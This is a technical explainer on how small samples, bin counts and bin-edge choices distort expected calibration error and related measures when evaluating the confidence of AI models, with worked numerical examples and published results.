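# How small samples and binning choices distort calibration claims in AI evaluations

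## What calibration error is and how it is computed

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a weather model that predicts a 70% chance of rain on a number of days. If the model is calibrated, it should rain on roughly 70% of them. Similarly, a calibrated AI model should be right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence, and so on. A calibrated model can still make many mistakes, provided its confidence is low where it makes them. Its confidence can therefore help people decide which answers to check.

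A single answer is either right or wrong, so it cannot show whether a stated confidence of 80% was correct. Evaluators have to collect many answers, group them by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. Binned expected calibration error (binned ECE) is the usual summary of that comparison. Wide groups can hide real calibration error, and small samples can produce apparent error by chance alone.

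### From an answer to a pair of numbers

Every measure below is computed from a list of pairs $(c_i, y_i)$, one for each answer. The confidence $c_i$ is the probability the model assigns to answer $i$ being right. The label $y_i$ is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

A language model's confidence in an answer can come from three sources. The first is the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of these probabilities, so that long answers do not get lower confidence just for being long. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 have a product of 0.43 but a geometric mean of 0.76.

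The evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, prompts each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The remaining option is to ask the model the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as its confidence, so eight matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.8. The intuition, according to *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025), is that a confident model should give stable answers, though a model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

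These methods give different numbers, and none is best in every setting. Earlier evaluations, summarised in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), found that stated confidence is systematically too high and varies a lot with the prompt. For mathematical question answering, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that overconfidence in estimates based on token probabilities is particularly pronounced when they use only the tokens of the final answer.

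Kim and Kang show that the measuring procedure alone can make the same answers look underconfident or overconfident. Across five open models and four question sets, they kept each answer and its label fixed and changed only the text placed before the answer when they measured its token probability. Mean token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The answers looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 model-and-dataset combinations with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt.

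Computing calibration error also requires a rule for marking answers right or wrong. Phan and colleagues had another language model, o3-mini, judge whether each answer matched the reference. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, counts an answer as right if a verifier accepts the proof. When Kim and Kang switched from a lenient text match to an exact one, measured accuracy fell by 0.106 on average, so any confidence score that was already too high exceeded accuracy by that much more. A calibration figure therefore depends on how the model's confidence is read and how its answers are marked, as well as on the model itself.

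### True calibration error

Suppose an evaluator could put every question in some population to the model. For each level of confidence $C$ there would be a real probability of being right, $\Pr(Y=1 \mid C)$. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as the case where this probability equals $C$ at every level. True calibration error is the average gap between the two, and it comes in an absolute and a squared form:

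$$\text{absolute: } \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Pr(Y=1 \mid C) - C|\,\big] \qquad\qquad \text{squared: } \mathbb{E}\big[(\Pr(Y=1 \mid C) - C)^2\big]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the population of questions. If a model answers half its questions with confidence 0.9 and gets 70% of those right, and answers the other half with confidence 0.6 and gets 60% right, its absolute error is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.10$. Its squared error is $0.5 \times 0.04 = 0.02$. The square root, 0.14, is back on the scale of probabilities, and Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) call this root the calibration error in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*.

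*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that calibration belongs to a confidence score paired with a distribution of questions, not to the score alone. Humanity's Last Exam is an example. Its organisers removed questions that leading models could already answer, and the eight models in their early-2025 results had accuracies of 2.7% to 13.4% and calibration errors of 73% to 89%. Those errors are far too large to be due to chance. But this kind of filtering lowers accuracy without lowering confidence, unless the model can tell that a question is hard, so the figures are weak evidence of how well calibrated the same models are on ordinary questions.

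### Bins, ECE and RMS calibration error

The true calibration error cannot be calculated from a finite test. Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so a particular value such as 0.8137 may occur once or never, which is too little data to estimate how often answers with that confidence are correct. The standard solution is to group answers with similar confidence into bins.

The practice of checking calibration in bins comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) sorted 85 rain forecasts into five bands of stated probability, compared each band with how often it rained, and concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015) reduced the comparison to a single number called expected calibration error. Guo and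 colleagues made it standard in deep learning in 2017, when they used it to argue that the neural networks of the time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier.

With $n$ answers in $B$ bins, let $n_b$ be the number of answers in bin $b$, $\bar{c}_b$ their mean confidence and $\bar{y}_b$ the fraction that were right. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\big| \qquad\qquad \text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big(\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\big)^2}$$

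Binned ECE estimates the absolute form of the true error, and RMS (root-mean-square) calibration error estimates the root of the squared form. The "expected" in ECE is a misnomer, since nothing in the formula is a statistical expectation. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues prefer to read the E as "estimated" (*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, 2022).

There are two common ways to draw the bins. Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9. Equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of answers, so they are narrow where the model's confidences cluster and wide where they are sparse. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues used ten bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins, which Roelofs and colleagues described in 2022 as the most popular way to measure calibration error. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses 15 equal-mass bins instead, because equal-width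 binning would leave some high-confidence bins empty. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, computes RMS calibration error in bins of 100 predictions each.

Two papers that credit their RMS calibration error to Humanity's Last Exam report different binning. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* describes the metric as using 20 equal-width bins, while *TCSAlgBench* runs the released code with a bin setting of 40 on 398 proofs.

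The choice of bins matters more when the calibration error is small. Kim and Kang replaced their ten-bin ECE with three estimators that use no bins, and the gap between stated and token confidence moved by only 0.005 to 0.027. But they had 734 to 1,155 answers per combination, and their average ECEs were between about 0.3 and 0.4. A shift of 0.02 is minor next to an error of 0.3, but it is large enough to reverse the ranking of two models whose errors are 0.03 and 0.04.

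A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, with one point or bar per bin. A perfectly calibrated model's points would lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises plotting each point at the bin's mean confidence instead of its midpoint, since answers are often bunched at one end of a bin. The basic diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues point out, so a point based on three answers looks as reliable as one based on three hundred.

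### A worked example

Take a model that has answered 100 questions, with confidences that fall into five bins of 20 answers each.

| Confidence range | Mean confidence | Right, out of 20 | Accuracy | Absolute gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 0.65 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.75 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.85 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
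| 0.9–1.0 | 0.95 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.0000 |

The bins happen to be both equal-width and equal-mass, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Each holds a fifth of the answers, so each gap has a weight of 0.2:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.2 \times (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.00) = 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.06$$

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{0.2 \times (0.0025 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.01 + 0)} = \sqrt{0.005} \approx 0.071$$

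The 0.06 is equivalent to six answers out of 100. To match its confidence exactly, the model would have needed 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19 right answers in the five bins. It got 12, 11, 16, 15 and 19, which differ from those targets by one, two, one, two and zero.

On a reliability diagram, the first and third points would lie above the diagonal, the second and fourth below it, and the last on it. Overall, the model was right 73 times with a mean confidence of 0.75, so it was slightly overconfident.

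RMS calibration error is never smaller than ECE on the same bins, and the two are equal only when every bin has the same gap. Squaring gives large gaps more weight. If one bin had a gap of 0.30 and the others had none, ECE would still be 0.06, but RMS calibration error would rise to 0.13. Roelofs and colleagues use the squared form in their experiments because, in their view, extremely miscalibrated predictions tend to do more harm. An ECE from one paper is not comparable to an RMS calibration error from another, even when both appear as "calibration error (%)".

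### The Brier score

A model can reach zero calibration error without knowing anything about individual questions. If it gave all 100 answers above a confidence of 0.73, its confidence would equal its accuracy and its ECE would be exactly 0. It would also be useless for deciding which answers to check. The Brier score, from the 1950 paper on rain forecasts, penalises this. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and it needs no bins:

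$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Brier's original score summed the squared differences over both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, while the version above runs from 0 to 1. Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed, and the squared difference does this. If an answer has a 0.7 probability of being right, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 1.0 gives 0.30. Statisticians use the term "proper scoring rule" for a score whose expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one.

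The Brier score splits into two parts, which Kumar and colleagues describe as the squared calibration error and a "sharpness" term. The sharpness term is the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the real probability of being right at each confidence level. It is small when the model separates its answers into groups that are nearly all right and groups that are nearly all wrong. *AugMix* calls this term "refinement", and Lane uses "sharpness" for a different quantity, also called resolution, for which higher is better.

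In the worked example, assume that every answer carries exactly its bin's mean confidence. The calibration part is then 0.005, the figure already found under the square root. The sharpness part is the average of $0.60 \times 0.40$, $0.55 \times 0.45$ and so on, or 0.1765. The Brier score is their sum, 0.1815. The uninformative model, which always gives a confidence of 0.73, has a calibration part of 0 but a Brier score of 0.1971, so it does better on ECE and worse on the Brier score. Less than 3% of the 0.1815 comes from miscalibration, which is why a better Brier score is weak evidence of better calibration.

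### An estimate and the quantity behind it

The calibration error of 0.06 describes these 100 answers. When used to estimate the model's calibration error, it is a plug-in estimate, which puts sample averages straight into the formula without correcting for chance. In this example, one more or one fewer correct answer changes a bin's accuracy by 0.05, which is the entire gap between confidence and accuracy in the first and third bins.

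Such an estimate can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is the difference between an estimator's average result over many repeated samples and the true value. Variance measures how widely the results scatter from one sample to the next. A confidence interval, which is unrelated to the model's own confidence, is a range calculated from the data by a method that would capture the true value in a set share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Roelofs and colleagues concentrate on bias because it stays unknown, whereas an evaluator can gauge variance by resampling the answers already collected.

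## How bins hide miscalibration

Binned ECE averages confidence and accuracy within each bin before taking the absolute difference between them. If a model is overconfident on some answers in a bin and underconfident on others, the errors offset each other and only the remainder counts towards the ECE. More data does not fix this, because the offsetting comes from grouping the answers.

The worked example of 100 answers, with an ECE of 0.06 over five bins, shows how much can disappear. In the first three bins, the model got one more, two fewer and one more right than its confidence implied. If the evaluator merges these bins, the surpluses and the shortfall cancel: mean confidence is 0.65, and 39 right out of 60 is also 0.65. Merging the last two bins gives 34 right out of 40, an accuracy of 0.85 against a mean confidence of 0.90. With these two wide bins,

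$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.02$$

Putting all 100 answers in a single bin also gives an ECE of 0.02, the difference between the overall accuracy of 0.73 and the mean confidence of 0.75. No grouping of these answers can give a lower ECE. The ECE with wide bins is a third of the ECE with five bins, even though the model and its answers are the same.

### Why averaging can only lower the error

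With unlimited data, the binned value never exceeds the true calibration error. Kumar and colleagues prove this with Jensen's inequality, under which a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. A convex function, such as the absolute value or the square, is one whose graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points.

Let $g(C) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid C) - C$ be the gap at confidence $C$, positive where the model is underconfident and negative where it is overconfident. Let $w_b$ be the share of the population's questions whose confidence falls in bin $I_b$. The difference between accuracy and mean confidence in a bin is the average of $g$ over that bin, so

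$$\underbrace{\sum_b w_b \,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(C) \mid C \in I_b\big]\Big|}_{\text{binned error}} \;\le\; \sum_b w_b \,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|g(C)| \;\big|\; C \in I_b\big] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\,|g(C)|\,\big]}_{\text{true error}}$$

Jensen's inequality holds in each bin, so it also holds for the sum. Replacing the absolute value with the square gives the same result for the squared error and its root.

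Binned absolute calibration error equals the true error when the gap between confidence and accuracy never changes sign inside a bin. Binning therefore doesn't lower the absolute error of a model that is overconfident everywhere, however wide the bins are. Binned squared error falls below the true value whenever the gap varies inside a bin, even if its sign stays the same.

By the same argument, splitting existing bins cannot lower the binned error. Using more bins can still lower it if the edges move. In the worked example, two bins divided at 0.6 give an ECE of 0.04, while three bins divided at 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.02. Going from 5 to 10 to 20 equal-width bins splits the existing bins each time, but going from 10 to 15 moves most of the edges, so the error could rise or fall.

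*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) calculates how much error binning hides when errors alternate in sign. The model in question predicts a whole distribution for some number, such as tomorrow's temperature. If the model is calibrated, outcomes land equally often in every percentile of its predictions. Kipnis instead makes their frequency rise and fall in 50 regular cycles across the percentiles, which gives a true error of 0.127. With 10, 25 or 50 equal-width bins, each bin covers a whole number of cycles, so the highs and lows cancel and the binned error is 0. With 303 bins, Kipnis's formula gives a binned error of 0.122.

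The proof can also be read as showing that binned error is the true calibration error of a coarser model, one that replaces each confidence with the average for its bin. Both Kumar and colleagues and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) define binned error this way. A low binned error therefore describes the coarser model, not the original confidences that users see.

### A binned error of 0 and a true error of 0.49

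Kumar and colleagues also show that the loss can be almost total. For any fixed set of bins, they construct a model whose confidences are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51. In each bin, the model is right on every answer below a certain confidence and wrong on every answer above it, with the cutoff chosen so that the bin's accuracy equals its mean confidence. If a bin contains the confidences from 0.50 to 0.51, for example, the mean is 0.505, so the 50.5% of answers with the lowest confidence are right and the rest are wrong.

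Every bin then has a gap of zero, so the binned error is zero. But at any exact confidence value, the probability of being right is either 0 or 1, while the confidence is within 0.01 of 0.5. The true calibration error is therefore at least 0.49.

The construction proves that no set of bins is guaranteed to reveal miscalibration, but it is a poor guide to how much a typical test hides. Its true error is large only because the definition of true error treats confidences of 0.5001 and 0.5002 as unrelated. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the same point with a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time, so its true error is 0. If a tiny adjustment gives each question its own confidence, the true error jumps to 0.5, even though every confidence still rounds to 0.50.

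Binned ECE can change erratically with the number of bins. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) takes a model whose confidences all lie very close to 0.5 and computes its binned ECE on 1,000 samples, using every number of bins from 1 to 100. The result is about 0 when the number of bins is odd and about 0.5 when it is even. An odd number of equal-width bins puts 0.5 in the middle of a bin, so the errors on either side of it cancel, while an even number puts a bin edge at 0.5 and separates them.

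A bin can hide much less error when accuracy changes gradually with confidence. If accuracy is the same throughout a bin of width 0.1, the bin can hide an error of at most 0.05. It hides that much when a model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.90 and half a confidence of 1.00, and is right on 95% of each. The bin's mean confidence of 0.95 matches its accuracy, but every confidence is wrong by 0.05. That error is still larger than many of the differences papers report between models.

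### What happens when evaluators change the number of bins

Kumar and colleagues tested the effect in 2019 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used VGG16, an image classifier with an accuracy of 64.3%, and recalibrated it on 20,000 images with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts the model's scores into better-calibrated probabilities. They used another 5,000 images to set the edges of equal-mass bins and the remaining 25,000 to measure the error. They computed 90% confidence intervals from 1,000 bootstrap resamples, each drawn with replacement from the existing images.

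Kumar and colleagues measured a calibration error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues had used. Finer bins gave higher figures, and Kumar and colleagues concluded that the real error was at least twice as large. These figures are for the root of the squared error, but measured error also rose with the number of bins when they used the absolute form or equal-width bins. On CIFAR-10, a smaller image set, the repeats with the absolute form were inconclusive because the intervals were wide.

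The experiment is good evidence that 15 bins hid some miscalibration, but the factor of two is less certain because an estimate with no correction for chance rises as the bins get smaller, even with 25,000 images. Recalibrated models may also be unusually prone to cancellation, since a fitted curve removes most of the overall overconfidence or underconfidence and the remaining gaps are likely to alternate in sign.

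Three papers report similar sensitivity for newer models. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked language models to state their confidence on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured Laya, a decision model, on 1,065 items before and after two kinds of recalibration. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three confidence measures for small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions: the model's stated confidence, a classifier trained on its internal activations (a probe), and agreement among ten sampled answers.

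| What the evaluators measured | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, stated confidence | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 | Dai and Wang |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, stated confidence | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 | Dai and Wang |
| Laya, original confidence | 0.143 | 0.149 | 0.156 | *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* |
| Laya, after temperature scaling | 0.073 | 0.085 | 0.090 | *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* |
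| Qwen2.5, stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.037 | – | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5, probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | – | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5, sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.070 | – | Ghosh and colleagues |

All seven figures rise with more bins, the first four by up to about a quarter between 10 and 20 bins. Each figure is based on only around 1,000 answers, so part of the increase is probably due to chance rather than miscalibration that the wider bins had hidden. The rankings mostly stay the same. Laya's original confidences scored worst, and temperature scaling (a one-parameter recalibration) scored best, under all five of the paper's binning rules. The comparison between stated confidence and the probe depends more on the number of bins. They are practically tied with 10 bins, at 0.0326 and 0.0338, but the probe looks clearly worse with 15.

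Large calibration errors can be much less sensitive to the number of bins. When *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) recomputed the ECE of LLaMA-3 on non-English questions with 10 to 25 bins, the result stayed between 22.83% and 23.27%. The proof predicts this stability for a model whose gap has the same sign almost everywhere, although the paper does not test that explanation.

### Confidences that pile up at a few values

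Language models' stated confidences cluster near the top of the range, so ten equal-width bins don't give a detailed picture of calibration. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, 13,121 of 15,000 answers had a stated confidence of 90 or higher. With confidences like these, nearly all the weight in a ten-bin ECE falls on the top one or two bins, and the calculation is close to the single-bin case from the worked example.

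Dai and Wang measured the clustering in six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, across three question sets. The prompt allowed any whole number from 0 to 100, but the models used only 15 to 28 different values. The three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of each model's answers. GPT-5.2 stated 95 on 42.1% of questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68.4%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the questions where it stated 100% confidence. Those questions made up 68.4% of the total, so they alone have a weighted gap of $0.684 \times 0.21 \approx 0.14$, and the model's average ECE was 0.15. The ECE therefore reflects little more than Gemini's accuracy at 100% stated confidence.

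The tendency toward round numbers persists when the scale is not round. Dai and Wang asked for confidences from 0 to 73, and GPT-5.2 still gave a multiple of five 76.8% of the time, compared with 94.2% on the usual scale. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports similar clustering at a few high values in a benchmark of 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models. Many of the models trained to follow instructions also put nearly all their token probability on a single answer option, so reading confidence from token probabilities does not necessarily avoid the clustering.

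Equal-mass bins put more edges where the answers are, but they cannot meaningfully separate identical values. If 68% of answers have a confidence of exactly 1, an evaluator who wants ten equal bins can either keep the tied answers together and accept fewer, unequal bins, or divide them by something irrelevant, such as their order in the file. The choice between equal-width and equal-mass bins can matter more than the number of bins. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, Dai and Wang found an ECE of 0.082 with ten equal-width bins and 0.051 with ten equal-mass bins. When they asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20, the two ECEs differed by only 0.006.

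### Which side of the edge

Round numbers cause a further problem because the edges of equal-width bins are round numbers too. A stated confidence of 90% is exactly on the edge between the bins 0.8–0.9 and 0.9–1.0, and the evaluator has to put it in one of them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions using only three values:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Right answers above or below expectation |
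|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 90% | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | +2 |
| 95% | 40 | 34 | 0.85 | −4 |

If each of ten bins includes its upper edge, the 90% answers go in the 0.8–0.9 bin and the 80% answers in the bin below. Each of the three confidence values then has its own bin, and the ECE is $(0 + 2 + 4)/100 = 0.06$. If each bin includes its lower edge instead, the 90% answers join the 95% answers in the top bin. The surplus of two offsets half of the shortfall of four, and the ECE falls to 0.02. Fifteen bins would give 0.06 under either rule, because an edge at 0.933 separates the 90% answers from the 95% answers.

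Published definitions differ on which edge a bin includes. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) and *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) include the upper edge. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) includes the lower edge. Read literally, Leznik's formula has no bin for a confidence of exactly 1, so it would leave out most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also includes the lower edge but gives a confidence of exactly 1 its own bin.

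Code can fail to follow a stated rule for confidences that fall exactly on a bin edge. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 7 × 0.1 comes out slightly larger than 0.7. A program that calculates its edges this way will put a confidence of 70% in the lower bin, even if the rule assigns it to the upper one.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) supplements its ten-bin ECE with a smoothed measure to avoid jumps at bin edges. When a model uses only a few confidence values, a simpler solution is to give each value its own group. This avoids choosing bin edges and averaging across different confidences, but the groups for rarely used values may contain too few answers to be informative.

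### One confidence for every answer

A model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its accuracy, has an ECE of 0, as the uninformative model in the worked example does. Finer bins would not change this, because all its answers would still fall in one bin and its true calibration error is also 0.

To detect this, an evaluator needs to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common choice is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that gives every answer the same confidence produces only ties, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. But AUROC cannot replace ECE. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that raising every confidence by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged.

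Reporting accuracy alongside ECE does not reveal the miscalibration either. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that replacing a classifier's top probability on every input with its overall accuracy brings its ECE to 0 and leaves its accuracy unchanged. A reader who sees only these two numbers cannot tell that this has happened, and *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) names several calibration papers that reported little else. A low ECE is especially easy to obtain when accuracy is high. For example, a model that is right 97% of the time and always assigns 100% confidence to its answer has an ECE of only 0.03.

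The Qwen2.5 results show a milder version in practice. On the 842 questions, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033 with ten bins, against 0.068 for sampling agreement. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to stated confidences staying close to the models' overall accuracy of 28% after recalibration. They also measured resolution, the average squared difference between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, which is higher when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Sampling agreement had twice the resolution, 0.064 against 0.032, and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore favor stated confidence, even though it is worse at identifying wrong answers.

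Mixing easy and hard questions can also hide miscalibration, because the ECE on the whole benchmark can be lower than the ECE on any of its parts. Suppose a model always states 80% confidence and is right on 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones. With equal numbers of each, its ECE is 0, but on either group alone it is 0.15. Narrower bins cannot reveal this, because all the answers have the same confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found a similar pattern in real models, which were underconfident on some easy question sets and became more overconfident as questions got harder.

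## How small samples make calibrated models look miscalibrated

Binned ECE can also overstate miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model has a true calibration error of 0, but its measured ECE is almost always above 0 because the share of correct answers in each bin varies by chance. When bins hold few answers, this variation can be larger than the miscalibration an evaluator is looking for.

The middle bin of the worked example has 20 answers and a mean confidence of 0.75. A calibrated model would get 15 of them right on average, but the probability of exactly 15 is only about 20%. Averaged over all possible results, the gap between accuracy and mean confidence is 0.076, or about 1.5 answers.

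Over many repeated tests, the surpluses and shortfalls in this bin would balance out. They don't in ECE, which takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging, so a surplus of two answers in one bin and a shortfall of two in another count as four answers of error. Squaring the gaps has a similar effect. *V-ECE* (2026), which proposes a different estimator, points out that binned ECE uses the same answers to estimate each bin's accuracy and to measure how far confidence is from it, so any noise in the estimated accuracy adds to the measured distance.

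### Null ECE

Null ECE is the expected binned ECE of a perfectly calibrated model, given the same sample size, confidences and bins.

Suppose a bin holds $m$ independent answers, each with probability $p$ of being right. Over repeated tests, the bin's accuracy averages $p$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. Unless $m$ is very small, the accuracy roughly follows a normal distribution, and a normal variable lies on average $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ standard deviations from its mean. The expected absolute gap between the bin's accuracy and $p$ is therefore about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/(\pi m)}$.

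With $B$ equal-mass bins, each bin holds $m = n/B$ answers. If accuracy is near $p$ in all of them, every bin has the same expected gap, and so does their average:

$$\text{null ECE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2B\,p(1-p)}{\pi n}} \qquad\qquad \text{null squared error} \approx \frac{B\,p(1-p)}{n}$$

Squared calibration error doesn't need the normal approximation, because the average squared distance from the mean is the variance. The square root of that variance is the null value for RMS calibration error and is about 25% higher than the null ECE.

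For a calibrated model with an accuracy of 0.8, the formula gives these values of null ECE:

| Questions | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.143 |
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.064 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

With ten bins, a calibrated model would average an ECE of 0.10 on 100 questions and 0.03 on 1,000. Halving this null ECE takes four times as many questions or a quarter as many bins. The formula also assumes independent answers. If a benchmark asks several related questions about each passage, the answers carry less information than the same number of independent answers would, and the real null ECE is higher than the formula gives.

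Bins often hold unequal numbers of answers. *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026), a paper on fitting scientific simulators to data, derives a version for that case. With $n_b$ answers in bin $b$ and a confidence of $p_b$ at the middle of the bin,

$$\text{null ECE} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sum_b \sqrt{n_b\,p_b(1-p_b)}$$

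The paper takes the bin counts from the model's actual confidences. Assuming equally full bins would overstate the null ECE by giving too much weight to the bins around 0.5, where chance variation is greatest.

For the worked example, this formula gives a null ECE of 0.071, higher than the observed 0.06. The null RMS value is about 0.09, also higher than the observed 0.071. The 100 answers therefore provide no evidence of miscalibration, although the gaps of 0.10 in two of the five bins look large on a reliability diagram.

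The normal approximation is usually considered safe when a bin has at least five expected right answers and five expected wrong ones. The example's top two bins break this rule, with three and one expected wrong answers, but the exact binomial calculation still gives 0.069. The approximation is much worse for bins with a single answer. At a confidence of 0.5, the gap in such a bin is always 0.5, but the formula gives 0.40. At 0.95, the exact expected gap is 0.095, but the formula gives 0.17. An evaluator with very sparse bins should use the exact calculation or simulate a calibrated model.

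A drop in ECE after merging bins does not by itself show that the wider bins hide miscalibration, because a calibrated model's ECE would also drop on average. Merging the example's five bins into two reduced its ECE from 0.06 to 0.02, but the null ECE also fell, from 0.07 to 0.04, because wider bins hold more answers.

*Mixed neural posterior estimation* gives an example with real output, using 1,000 simulated test cases from a model of a queueing system. The observed ECE rose from 0.025 with 5 bins to 0.059 with 50. The null ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.056, so chance accounts for the whole increase. At every number of bins tested, the observed ECE was within the range expected of a calibrated model.

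### Bins of a fixed size

Some evaluators fix the number of answers per bin instead of the number of bins. *AugMix*, for example, uses bins of 100. Collecting more questions then creates more bins, each as noisy as before. With $b$ answers per bin, $B = n/b$, and the sample size drops out of the formula:

$$\text{null RMS calibration error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{B\,p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{b}}$$

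At an accuracy of 0.8, sampling noise alone gives a perfectly calibrated model a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.04 with bins of 100 questions and 0.063 with bins of 40, whether the test has 1,000 questions or 100,000. If the number of bins is fixed instead, going from 1,000 questions to 100,000 cuts this error by a factor of ten.

A larger test still makes the measured error of a calibrated model vary less around 0.04, so someone who gets 0.04 on several large tests could easily mistake it for a real property of the model. Results from different bin sizes are also not comparable. A model with a real RMS error of 0.03 would score about 0.05 in bins of 100, which is better than a perfectly calibrated model would score in bins of 40.

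### Why the bias is largest for well-calibrated models

Chance variation adds most to the measured error when the true error is small. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) attributes this to "folding". The measured gap at any level of confidence varies around the real gap. If the real gap is near zero, the measured gap can be positive or negative, and taking absolute values folds the negative results onto the positive side. If the real gap is large, almost all possible results have the same sign, so folding adds little to the measured error.

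Suppose the measured gap varies normally around the real gap with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $z$ be the size of the real gap divided by $\sigma$. The expected absolute gap is then

$$\sigma\,\big[\,2\varphi(z) + z\,(2\Phi(z) - 1)\,\big]$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution. The upward bias is $0.80\sigma$ when the real gap is zero, $0.17\sigma$ when it equals one standard deviation, and $0.02\sigma$ when it equals two. In a bin of 100 answers with an accuracy near 0.8, $\sigma$ is 0.04. A real gap of 0 would therefore measure 0.032 on average, a gap of 0.04 would measure 0.047, and a gap of 0.08 would measure 0.081.

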